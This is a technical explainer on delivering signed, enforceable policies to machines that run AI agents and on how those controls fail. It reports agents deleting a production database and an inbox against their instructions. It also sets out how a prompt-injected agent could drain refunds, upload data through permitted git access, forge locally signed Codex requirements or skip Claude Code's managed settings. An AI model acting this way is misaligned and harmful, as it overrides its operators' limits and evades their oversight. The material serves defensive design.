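# Sending signed policies to machines that run AI agents, and detecting drift in how the agents behave

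## Agent hosts, policies and the authority that issues them

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database client, an email account or a payment service. Companies that rely on agents often run them on many machines at once. Each machine has to enforce the current rules on what its agents may do, even if a rule changed a minute ago. Someone also has to notice when an agent stops behaving as it did when the company approved it. In one design, a central service sends signed rules to every machine. The system also records how each agent normally acts and compares later behaviour with that record.

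An *agent host* is the machine, virtual machine or container on which an agent runs. A *policy* is a set of machine-readable rules on which tools the agent may call, which files it may open, which network addresses it may reach and how much it may spend. In reinforcement learning the word means the behaviour a model has learned, but here, as in *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), it means something a machine can enforce once a person has specified it. A data-protection law is not a policy in this sense until somebody breaks it down into rules. The *central authority*, or control plane, is the service that compiles, signs and sends policies. On each host, a privileged program separate from the agent, called the *host service*, receives the policy and applies it.

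The last basic term is the *enforcement point*, the place where software checks an action against policy and allows or refuses it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a check for agents, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains a rule for a refund tool that is meant to let one named user issue refunds of "$500 or less". The rule tests whether the amount is below 500, so the enforcement point would refuse a refund of exactly $500. It also refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. The $500 mistake is harmless, but it is typical of how policies go wrong, because software enforces the rule as written even when its author meant something else.

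### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it starts work. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small car rental software company, despite instructions against destructive commands. One call to the cloud provider removed the data and the backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, quoted in HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, said that the instructions were in both Cursor's system prompt and the company's own project rules, and that both safeguards had failed at once.

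Two months earlier, an agent had deleted mail from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The same set-up had worked properly for weeks on a small test inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) suggests that the model's working memory lost the instruction when the software compressed a much larger inbox to fit. This explanation is a guess, because the agent, when asked afterwards, said it remembered the rule. The same article reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests and found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases.

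Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model receives the rule as a request and nothing stops it from acting otherwise. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point, that an instruction makes some courses of action less likely but does not block them. Across many machines, even unlikely violations add up. If a thousand agents each handle 100 refunds a day and break a prompt rule once in 10,000 refunds, the company pays out ten forbidden refunds a day on average.

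The alternative relies on the fact that a model only produces text, which other software turns into tool calls, so a check can sit between the two. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted for this purpose. In its examples, the customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter. Quantities and amounts come from the model, and the rule restricts them to permitted values.

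*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) measured how much such a check helps on simulated airline bookings. The agents received the airline's rules as text, but the booking tools accepted any well-formed request, even one the rules forbade. With a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. The researchers then placed four short programs in front of the tools. Each program read the proposed change and the current booking, and either allowed the change or rejected it with a reason. Over 250 runs per condition, the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but no second set of runs tested that gain. The checks rejected at least one change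 in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs, so the stronger model was still attempting changes that the rules forbade.

The details of that experiment give less support to checks in general. One of the four programs accounted for nearly all the improvement, and only 5% of another's rejections were correct. In a retail setting where the tools already enforced their own rules, the extra checks added little. Reddy and colleagues also built their checks to *fail open*, so if a check crashes, the agent's action goes ahead. If a check that *fails closed* crashes, it stops the agent.

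Placing a check outside the model is also not enough if the agent can skip it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes a check that the agent chooses to call from one that every action must pass through. Some rules can't be checked exactly. For example, no program can decide with certainty whether an answer flatters the user. Baracaldo, who gives this example, accepts softer methods for such cases and still sees a use for prompts as guidance. A refund ceiling, by contrast, can be checked exactly with a few lines of code that compare the refund with the limit.

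### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

A check outside the model is only as good as the policy it applies. Thousands of machines receive that policy over a network, so protecting it in transit requires standard cryptography.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash. For a sound function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two machines can therefore check whether they hold the same policy by comparing hashes a few dozen characters long.

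A public-key signature uses a pair of matching keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature for exactly that file, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. A host that has the authority's public key fixed in advance (a *pinned key*) can recognise files the authority signed, no matter who delivered them.

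An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. Anyone who holds a token can usually use it, so designers limit the damage from theft by making tokens expire, sometimes within minutes. The holder must then keep getting new ones, and the issuer can cut off access by not renewing them.

### One policy change from start to finish

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent hosts, and some of its agents answer customers and issue refunds. Policy version 15 allowed these agents to refund up to $5,000 at a time. Version 17, now in force, limits each refund to $500.

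TapPass, a vendor of control software for agents, has described in detail how such a change would reach the hosts, though most of the system was still planned at the time. TapPass' *Overview*, last updated on 7 May 2026, lists a gateway for model calls, a sandbox and an audit log as shipped. It marks the policy compiler, signed delivery and the host service as concepts for the third quarter of 2026, and drift detection as a concept for the fourth. In May, the front page of TapPass's public documentation covered the gateway and a programming library but did not mention signed delivery. No announcement that the planned parts had shipped could be found by early December 2026. Figures such as delivery in under five seconds are therefore targets.

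Related components exist elsewhere. AWS made its tool-call checks generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). In October the software company ServiceNow announced an "AI Passport", a signed credential stating what an agent may do (Help Net Security, *ServiceNow gives AI agents a passport*, 2026).

In the TapPass design, the change begins when an operator lowers the ceiling. Rules exist at three levels (the organisation, the project and the single agent), and the compiler merges them so that the strictest wins. An agent whose own settings still allow $5,000 is therefore limited to $500 once the organisation's rule sets that lower ceiling. According to TapPass' *Policy compiler*, the authority then writes the merged rules into one file for each agent installation and signs the file with its private key. Each installation has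 its own version number, but for simplicity the example uses a single number for all of them and one agent per host.

The authority then pushes the file to every host whose policy is out of date. Hosts also fetch their policy when they start up or reconnect. A loop that TapPass' *Sync* calls reconciliation supports both routes. The authority compares the *desired version*, the one it wants on a host, with the *applied version*, the one the host last reported enforcing, and sends the policy again if they differ.

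The message has six fields, and the host service makes four checks on it.

| Field | In the example | Check by the host service |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox_id` | The identifier of one agent installation | Must match the installation enrolled on this host |
| `policy_version` | 17 | Must be higher than the applied version |
| `issued_at` | 10:00 | None |
| `expires_at` | 10:05 | Must not lie in the past |
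| `compiled_policy` | Rules on network, files, tools, code, budget; compliance labels | None of its own; the signature covers it |
| `signature` | The authority's signature over the whole message | Must verify against the pinned key |

If any check fails, the host service rejects the message and keeps its current policy. The host receives the pinned key at enrolment through a single-use link that expires after 15 minutes. The `budget` rules cap the agent's own consumption, such as its daily model usage. A refund limit belongs in the tool rules, where TapPass (2026) provides for maximum amounts on financial tools.

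Once the message passes, the host service writes the new policy to disk, then renames it over the old file in one indivisible step, so a program that reads the file at that moment gets either the whole old policy or the whole new one. TapPass' *Compiled Policy* makes the file read-only for the agent, which runs without privileges under a different user account. Small translation programs then turn the policy into the settings that each enforcement point understands. Some settings reload while the agent runs, but others, such as file restrictions, require the agent's container to restart.

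The host finally sends an acknowledgement, and the authority records when version 17 took effect there. If none arrives in time, TapPass' *Live policy push channel* has the authority try again. (The acknowledgement travels upward, on a channel that TapPass otherwise describes as one-way.)

An agent may be halfway through paying a $3,000 refund when the ceiling drops. TapPass leaves open what should happen then, but tentatively favors letting the call finish under the old policy. The authority also issues each agent two access tokens, one for model calls and one for tool calls. Both are valid for five minutes and renewed with each push, so an agent cut off from updates soon loses the ability to act. When a new policy narrows what an agent may do, TapPass says in one place that the authority revokes the old tokens at once, and in another that they stay valid until they expire. In the second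 case, an agent could keep using tokens issued under version 15 for up to five minutes after the company had withdrawn that version.

### Adversaries and faults

A policy delivery system can fail through malice, error or bad luck, and a safeguard against one may not protect against another.

| Adversary or fault | What it involves | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the network | Power to delay, drop, copy and resend messages | Resends a recorded version 15 message (*replay*) to bring back the $5,000 ceiling (*rollback*), or withholds version 17 (*freeze*) |
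| Compromised agent process | The agent's own rights and tokens | Issues refund after refund just under $500 |
| Compromised host | Full control of the machine, host service included | Acknowledges version 17 and enforces nothing |
| Stolen signing key | Power to sign whatever hosts will accept | Signs a version 18 with no ceiling |
| Mistaken operator | Legitimate access and a wrong rule | Publishes version 18 with a ceiling of $50,000 |
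| Outage | A broken link or a failed authority, with no adversary | Leaves some hosts on version 15 |

An agent process can go wrong without a break-in. *Prompt injection*, in which somebody plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, can cause this, and so can an error by the model. The enforcement point receives the same forbidden request in each case.

TapPass's list of what an attacker can and cannot do covers only this adversary. According to the list, someone who controls the agent process cannot alter the policy, forge an update, replay an older one or reach the administrators' functions, but can use the agent's current tokens for about five minutes. The sample policy in TapPass's *Compiled Policy* allows 60 tool calls a minute, so five minutes of $500 refunds from one host would total $150,000, or $1.5 million under version 15. A planned detector for repetitive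 calls might end the session sooner. But the five minutes start only when the authority stops renewing the tokens, and nothing would prompt it to stop until somebody notices that the agent is misbehaving.

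## What a signature on a policy proves

A valid signature on policy version 17 shows that somebody who could use the authority's private key signed exactly those bytes. The company also wants to know whether its 10,000 hosts now refuse a $3,000 refund. Four things must be true before it can conclude, as is commonly argued, that the hosts enforce what the authority decided because they accept only signed policies.

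1. The private key is secret, so only the authority can sign.
2. The checking code on the host is intact, and so is the pinned key.
3. The signed bytes are the rules that the enforcement points apply.
4. The person behind the signature was entitled to make this change.

All four could hold while a host enforces an old policy, because the signature on version 15 remains valid after version 17 comes out. The policy may also contain a mistake that the right people approved.

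### How each premise can fail

A thief with a copy of the key can sign a version 18 that has no refund ceiling, and every host will accept it. Companies often keep signing keys in hardware that computes signatures and never releases the key, but an intruder who controls the server in front of that hardware can still get any file signed. In August 2008 Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, disclosed that an intruder on its systems had signed a small number of packages of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. A company therefore has to control who can submit files for signing, as well as keep the key secret.

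The code that checks signatures may be missing altogether. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source library that checks agents' actions against rules, lacked it for policies in May 2026. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), an architecture decision record that proposes a remedy, acknowledges that the toolkit loads any file on disk that parses as a valid policy, so an attacker who can write to the policy folder can silently change the rules for every agent in the deployment. The toolkit already had the necessary cryptography, since Microsoft (2026) had announced in April that the toolkit signs and verifies plugins.

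A signature check added to the toolkit would itself need protection. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, points out that the toolkit runs in a layer of Python code around the agent, not in the operating system's kernel. The project recommends separate containers for stronger isolation. An agent that could overwrite the library's files could remove the signature check along with the rest of the library. TapPass's separate host service should keep a misbehaving agent from doing this, but it can't stop somebody who controls the whole machine.

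Hosts can enforce different rules from the ones an administrator reviewed and signed, even when every signature is valid and every program runs as its developers wrote it. Many policy files use YAML, a text format in which an author can set the same field twice, by accident or maliciously. If a file sets the refund ceiling to $500 on one line and $5,000 further down, one program may use the first value and another the last. An administrator could then review and sign a $500 ceiling while the hosts enforce $5,000.

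Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers two more examples. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains how a company can make Codex run a script that checks each shell command against the company's rules. The central configuration contains only the script's location, and the company has to deliver the script separately. Anyone who can edit the script on a machine can change what Codex enforces there without changing the configuration. The configuration can also hold strict rules for laptops and looser ones for build servers, and Codex selects between them by the machine's name. OpenAI warns administrators not to treat that name as proof of the device's identity. A user who can rename a laptop might therefore get the looser rules from a configuration that nobody has tampered with.

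A host can also receive a new policy before it applies all of the policy's rules. In TapPass's design, file restrictions take effect only when the agent's container restarts. Until then, a host may hold version 17 but still apply the file restrictions from version 15.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the person who changed a rule was entitled to change it. Suppose a project manager is allowed to set rules for one project, but uses a fault in the policy compiler to raise the ceiling for the whole organisation. TapPass's authority would still sign the merged file, and the signature would be valid. None of the message's six fields identifies who changed a rule or at what level. The hosts therefore cannot check entitlement afterwards, so the authority must check it before signing.

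### Checking on the host who may change what

ADR 0029 would move part of that last check to the host. Microsoft's documentation lists it as proposed, so it is evidence of what careful designers worry about, but it doesn't show what works in practice. Unlike TapPass, it addresses a situation where several publishers, such as a company's platform team and an outside compliance specialist, each supply packages of rules called bundles, and whoever operates the agents decides which publishers to trust.

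A bundle is an archive that contains rule files and a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. The publisher signs only the manifest, using Ed25519, a widely used public-key signature scheme. This one signature covers all the rules. If somebody changes a character in a rule file, the file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they then correct the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer verifies.

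The program that loads a bundle computes the hashes from the raw bytes, before anything parses them as YAML. It rejects archives with missing or unlisted files. It also rejects YAML that sets the same field twice, so a policy cannot set two refund ceilings. Microsoft also recommends that the loader keep the verified contents in memory. If the loader wrote them to disk and read them back, an attacker could swap a file between the check and the use.

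The operator records its choices in a trust file on each deployment. The file starts empty, so no bundle loads at first. For each publisher, the operator adds the hashes of the public keys to accept, a minimum version, and the kinds of rules the publisher may affect. A publisher also lists its current keys on its website, but the loader accepts a key only if the operator has pinned it, so an attacker who takes over the website can't introduce a new key.

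The kinds of rules are refusals, permissions, outgoing network access, cost controls, content filters and requirements for human approval. In Microsoft's example, the corporate publisher may change every kind except network access, and a community publisher may change only permissions and content filters. Each manifest lists the kinds of rules the author says the bundle changes, but the loader checks the rules themselves, so a bundle that lists only content filters but also changes a spending limit fails the check. The loader rejects any bundle with a section it doesn't recognise, unless the operator has chosen to allow unknown sections.

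These limits restrict which kinds of rule a publisher can change, but not the direction or size of the change. A publisher allowed to lower a spending limit to $100 can also raise it to $50,000.

Bundles can conflict, so ADR 0029 has a rule for combining them. The loader first collects the refusals from all bundles, including those that other bundles depend on, and only then considers permissions. No bundle may remove or narrow a refusal that comes from another. How much this protects the $500 ceiling depends on how its author wrote it:

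| How the author wrote the ceiling | Another bundle permits refunds up to $5,000 | Result for a $3,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| "Refuse refunds above $500" | The refusal takes precedence | Refused |
| "Permit refunds up to $500", with everything else refused by default | No written refusal contradicts the new permission | Allowed |

The table assumes that the other publisher is allowed to change permissions, as the community publisher is in Microsoft's example. An operator who wants a ceiling to hold should write it as a refusal. Even then, the protection applies only among bundles loaded together, and nothing in the proposal seems to stop a publisher from dropping its own refusal in its next version.

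By default, the loader also requires each bundle to have an entry in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not delete from. A thief who signs a bundle with a stolen key must then leave evidence in the log before any host will load the bundle, though this only helps if somebody is watching the log.

The log, or the program that installs bundles from it, must also reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version but different content. Microsoft argues that this stops a thief with the publisher's key from reissuing version 1.2.0 of a health-privacy policy with altered rules. The thief could still sign a version 1.2.1, but hosts would keep using the exact bundle recorded in their lockfile until an operator installed the update. That leaves some time to notice the forgery, depending on how quickly the operator installs updates.

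The publisher withdraws a bundle by posting a signed revocation to the log. Operators can also block a bundle or key themselves, immediately, by adding its hash to the trust file. Any currently trusted key can sign a revocation, and nobody can undo one, so someone who stole such a key could revoke the publisher's genuine bundles and force it to issue new versions. A host working offline may also miss a revocation, because its stored proof that a bundle is in the log can't show whether the publisher revoked the bundle afterwards.

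All of this depends on the trust file, which has no signature. An attacker who can edit it can pin their own key, and then every later check passes. Microsoft assumes that the operating system or the deployment tools protect the file, and lists signing it as future work. The loader records the file's hash and modification time at every start, so that an edit leaves a trace. If the file were signed, the host would need another key to check it, and that key would need protection too, since every chain of signatures ends in a file or chip that the host trusts without checking.

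### A signature that the client makes itself

What a signature proves depends heavily on who holds the signing key, as OpenAI's Codex shows. Companies on OpenAI's business plans can set requirements centrally, such as barring users from turning off approval prompts or running the agent outside its sandbox. Codex downloads these requirements and stores a signed copy on the user's machine, which it reuses until the copy expires. If the signature doesn't match or the copy belongs to a different user, Codex ignores it and downloads the requirements again.

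The Codex client, not OpenAI's server, makes this signature after the download, using a key that OpenAI compiles into every copy of the program. The signature is a keyed hash (HMAC), which uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so anyone who can check a signature can also forge one. Codex is open source, so anyone can read the key.

The developers chose this knowingly. In a February 2026 note on the change, reproduced in the code mirror *cloud requirements* (2026), they explained that they sign the copy to prevent "unsophisticated tampering". They wrote that determined circumvention is outside their threat model because a user could compile Codex without any of these checks.

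Their reasoning is sound for a user who controls the machine, because such a user can replace the checking code and defeat a public-key signature too. But a public-key signature does help when an attacker can write files but can't replace the program. Suppose an administrator has installed Codex so that ordinary users can't modify it, and instructions hidden in a web page get the agent to overwrite the stored requirements. If the sandbox lets the agent write to that file, the agent could sign a looser set with the key compiled into Codex, and Codex would accept it at its next start. With a public-key signature, the private key would stay on OpenAI's server, so the agent could still delete or damage the stored copy but could not forge one. A system that treats the agent as a possible adversary, as TapPass's does, therefore needs public-key signatures.

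### Recovering from a stolen key

If each host has only one pinned public key, theft of the matching private key is hard to recover from. The authority can't just sign a message telling hosts to trust a new key, because the thief can sign one too. Someone has to install the new key on every host by another route, which could take days for 10,000 hosts. Until a host gets the new key, forged policies would still pass its signature check.

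People who distribute software updates faced this problem first. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and colleagues, 2010) argued that designers should expect keys to be compromised and limit what an attacker can do with each one. The paper's design is The Update Framework (TUF), whose specification divides signing among four roles. The files that TUF calls targets are software packages in its original use and would be policies here.

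| Role | What its keys sign | Usual place of the keys | What a thief could do with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline, with several people | Replace all other keys |
| Targets | The hashes of the policies | Offline where possible | Sign a forged policy, but delivering it also takes the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the policy lists belong together | Often online | Little without the timestamp key |
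| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | Online | Keep hosts on the policies they already have |

The timestamp key is used to sign often and automatically, so it has to be on a connected server, where theft is most likely. TUF makes that acceptable by giving the key very little power. The root keys, which have the most power, stay in storage except when some key changes.

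A role can also require several signatures. If a company has three root keys and any two must sign, a thief with only one key can't sign for the role. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.03%. The thefts aren't independent if all three keys sit in the same cloud account, because one break-in takes them all. Requiring two signatures also means that the company is locked out of the role if two of the three keyholders lose their keys.

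If a thief steals the targets key while the hosts trust root file 4, the company publishes root file 5, which lists a new targets key in place of the old one. A host accepts file 5 only if it has signatures from enough of the root keys listed in file 4 and enough of those listed in file 5. The signatures from file 4's keys show that the previous keyholders approved the change. Those from file 5's keys matter when the root keys themselves change, because they show that the new keyholders have working keys. A host that was offline during several changes fetches files 5, 6 and 7 in order and checks each against the one before.

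From then on the host rejects anything signed with the old targets key, including the company's genuine policies, so the company must sign its current policies again. If the thief has enough root keys to meet the requirement, the company can't fix the problem over the network and must go back to installing new keys host by host.

ADR 0029 provides some of this. An operator can pin a recovery key for a publisher, and that key can sign revocations but not bundles. For planned changes, the operator pins the old and new keys side by side until bundles signed with the old one are too old to load, which takes 365 days by default. This avoids a sudden switch, but a thief who obtains the old key during the overlap can still sign bundles with it unless the operator revokes it. Revoking the key stops every bundle signed with it from loading, including legitimate ones.

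TUF suits policy delivery less well than software releases. A software company can take a day to bring its targets keys out of storage for a release, but TapPass aims to deliver a new policy in under five seconds, which is too fast for a person to retrieve an offline key. The key that signs policies therefore has to be online, where an intruder at the authority can use it. TUF would still let the company recover afterwards, but it would do little to prevent the first forged policy.

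A company could reduce that exposure by dividing the rules between offline and online keys. Several people would sign the organisation-wide refusals, such as the $500 ceiling, with offline keys, and an online key would sign everything else. A combining rule like ADR 0029's would prevent rules signed with the online key from removing a refusal. The company could then tighten rules within seconds but would take longer to loosen an organisation-wide limit, which suits most emergencies.

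### When the signature scheme itself has to change

Replacing a key doesn't help if the signature scheme is broken. Every host holds the public key, and an attacker who has broken the scheme can use it to forge signatures without stealing the private key. Storing the private key offline therefore doesn't prevent forgery, and neither does requiring two signatures if both keys use the broken scheme.

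The known threat to today's schemes is a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist yet. Slides from the US standards agency NIST (Regenscheid, 2026) list EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, among the schemes that such a machine could break. NIST settled its timetable for retiring these schemes in October 2026, when it published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST will deprecate EdDSA and several older schemes after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. The most sensitive US federal systems must switch their signatures by the end of 2031. NIST notes that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. ADR 0029 permits only Ed25519 for signing bundles, so an operator who adopted it as written would need a revised design within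 a few years.

The timetable became less certain in December 2026 for another reason. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm, so operators can't tell from the statement whether it concerns any signature scheme, including the one their own hosts use. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both still brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

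Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US security agencies had already said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also intends to publish a faster timetable for retiring the older schemes but has given no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

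Replacing the signature scheme for policies is in one way less urgent than replacing encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once computers are powerful enough, whereas a forged policy is useful only while hosts accept the old scheme. The company still has to switch every host to a new scheme before the first practical forgery, and nobody can know in advance when that will be.

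The extra length of post-quantum signatures hardly matters here. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes. A signature under ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, takes 2,420 bytes at the lowest security level, according to Regenscheid, and roughly 4,600 at the highest. Sending the longest version to 10,000 hosts adds about 46 megabytes in total to each policy change.

Deciding which new scheme to trust is harder. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a company that had pinned HAWK keys early would have had to change again. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics that underlies ML-DSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*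 (2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that this attack falls far short of compromising the current standards, though they expect it to improve. The panel encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly.

A hybrid signature on a policy consists of two signatures, one from an established scheme and one from a post-quantum scheme. The host must require both. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to break the weaker scheme, so adding the second scheme makes the system less secure.

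The order of the change matters too. The company first sends the hosts code that can check the new scheme. It then sends the new public key, signed with the old key, while the old scheme is still secure. TUF supports this step because its root file records the scheme for each key. Next, the company signs its policies again with the new key. Finally, the hosts stop accepting signatures made only with the old scheme. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives similar advice on software and firmware, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, and warns against leaving old settings switched on afterwards.

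Some hosts can't follow this sequence because the manufacturer fixed the key or the checking code in hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA as warning that such devices may need costly replacement. The other hosts need to receive the new key before anybody breaks the old scheme. Otherwise, they can't distinguish the authority's new key from an attacker's, and the company has to enrol every machine again.

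## What it means for policy to flow one way

TapPass calls its policy delivery unidirectional and says that the agent has "no upward channel". These phrases can describe three different properties.

| Property | What it rules out | In TapPass's design |
|---|---|---|
| No upward data | Any message from a host to the authority | Absent |
| No requests | An agent asking for more permission | Present in the agent library, but a blocked call can work as a request |
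| No upward control | Anything an agent sends changing its own policy | Present, as long as a person approves every change |

A hardware data diode is a network device that can stop all data from flowing upward, from the hosts to the authority. For example, it can have a light source on the authority's side and only a light sensor on the hosts' side, so no signal can travel back. A compromised host could not attack the authority over that link, but the authority would never learn which policy version a host had applied or how its agents were behaving.

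TapPass needs information from its hosts. They acknowledge each policy and report the version they hold when they reconnect. TapPass also plans to carry behaviour records back over the same infrastructure, and prefers a two-way connection so that hosts can reply. The agent sends data upward with every model call, because those calls pass through TapPass's gateway. The authority therefore has to treat everything it receives from hosts as possibly hostile.

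The agent library has no function for requesting more permission, and TapPass calls for an automatic code check to block any attempt to add one. This would stop honest developers from building such a feature, but not a compromised agent, which can write its own network request without the library. Something outside the agent has to refuse that request.

### Privilege separation step by step

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes privilege separation, which runs parts of an application with different levels of privilege so that an attacker who exploits a programming error in an unprivileged part doesn't gain the rights of the privileged part. In TapPass's design the host service is the privileged part and the agent is the unprivileged one.

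1. The host service holds a certificate that identifies the machine. The authority delivers policy only to a service with that certificate.
2. The host service owns the policy file and runs under a different account from the agent. The file's permissions allow reading but not writing.
3. The agent gets only a read-only mount of the policy. Even if somebody sets the file permissions wrongly, the agent's attempts to write there fail.
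4. The agent gets its two short-lived tokens. Neither carries administrative rights, so the authority refuses any attempt to edit a policy with them.
5. Network rules in the operating system's kernel let the agent connect only to listed addresses.

On Linux, the host service has to mount the folder containing the policy file read-only, rather than the file itself. Each update renames a new file over the old one, so a mount of the single file would keep showing the agent the old version.

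The token check is the most dependable of these protections, because the authority performs it on its own servers. The example list of permitted addresses in TapPass' *Kernel ring* includes every subdomain of tappass.ai, so the network rules would not block an administrative interface on one of them. On Linux, the agent doesn't start if the host service fails to set up network isolation, but on macOS and Windows, TapPass is inclined to ship the first version without the kernel rules and show a warning. An agent on those systems could try any address, and only the tokens would keep it from changing a policy at the authority.

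### What a compromised agent can still do

If instructions hidden in a customer's email take over the refund agent, it can issue refunds of up to $500. It can also read every limit in its policy file, even with read-only access, and keep its tool calls just below the number allowed per minute. It could find the same limits by trial and error, but that would leave a series of refused calls in the log.

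The agent can also misuse addresses it needs. TapPass's sample policy permits github.com and the `git` command, which developers use to upload code. A rule that permits a whole domain permits an attacker's repositories as well as the company's. If the hidden instructions include a password for the attacker's repository, the agent could upload customer records there without breaking the network rule.

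TapPass writes part of the policy into the settings of agent programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and those programs then check their own actions. TapPass calls this enforcement "cooperative". It stops working as soon as an attacker controls the agent process, so a company shouldn't rely on it to limit refunds.

Finally, the agent can attack the boundary. The agent and the host service share a kernel, and a serious flaw in the kernel or the service could give the agent administrative rights. Privilege separation reduces the amount of code that must be free of such flaws, but doesn't eliminate it.

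### What changes when the host is compromised

An attacker with administrative rights on the machine can edit the policy file, replace the pinned key and turn off the network rules, and still acknowledge every new policy version. The attacker also gets the machine's certificate and the tokens of every agent on it. The certificate lasts an hour, but the host service can renew it, so the attacker probably can too until somebody removes the machine from the system.

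An attacker who compromises a host still lacks the authority's private key, so they can't forge policies for other hosts. Whether a rule still holds on the compromised host depends on where the check runs.

| Rule | Where software checks it | Agent process compromised | Host compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool rules in the agent program's own settings | Inside the agent process | Fails | Fails |
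| Permitted files and network addresses | The host's kernel | Holds | Fails |
| Daily model budget | TapPass's gateway, off the host | Holds | Holds |
| Refund ceiling | A tool broker, off the host | Holds | Holds if the payment service accepts calls only from the broker |

The tool broker is a server that checks the agent's tool calls and passes them on. TapPass would keep the passwords for outside services in its own vault, so a compromised host would have no password for calling the payment service directly. If a company stores that password on the agent host instead, an attacker who controls the host can issue refunds of any size the payment service accepts.

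### Claude Code's central settings

Claude Code is a useful comparison because it normally runs under the account of the person using it. A company can set rules for it on Anthropic's servers, and the program downloads these "server-managed settings" at startup and every hour. Anthropic describes them as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device the company doesn't manage, a user can bypass them without administrator rights.

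Claude Code skips the policy download if the user sets an environment variable that points it to another model provider. An agent that can run unrestricted commands under the same account could presumably set that variable in the user's startup files, so that the next session skips the download. Claude Code has no equivalent of TapPass's separate account for the agent.

Anthropic advises companies that need stronger enforcement to deliver the settings through device management, the software IT departments use to configure staff computers. The operating system can then prevent the user from editing the settings file. That restores some privilege separation, although anyone with administrator rights can probably still get around it. Device settings don't apply to sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud machines, so a company that also uses those has to configure them separately.

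Claude Code also protects users from their own central authority. Central settings can include hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically, for example after every file edit. Somebody who took over a company's administrator account could use a hook to run commands on every developer's computer. In an interactive session, Claude Code therefore asks the user to approve any hook, as well as settings that reroute network traffic or weaken the sandbox. If the user refuses, the program exits, so the user can't reject the settings and keep using Claude Code.

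That veto doesn't apply in a non-interactive run, such as a scheduled script, where Claude Code applies the settings for that run without approval. Some sessions with a person present also count as non-interactive, including those in the chat panel of the VS Code extension. An attacker with the administrator account could still reach all of these sessions.

### When people act on what an agent sends

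Suppose the refund agent asks for permission to pay a $700 refund, and an operator responds by raising the ceiling to $700. The agent's message led to the change, but the operator made it. A useful definition of "no upward control" is that no message from the agent can change the policy unless someone with the right to change it decides to do so. If the term ruled out all influence, operators could never read the agent's logs or listen to its complaints.

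NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a product that is designed to allow such requests. When OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, blocks a network connection, the agent can propose a new rule. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects it, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The feature is off by default. NVIDIA tells developers to judge the proposed rule itself and to treat the agent's explanation only as supporting context. This is sensible because a compromised agent can write a convincing explanation for a dangerous rule.

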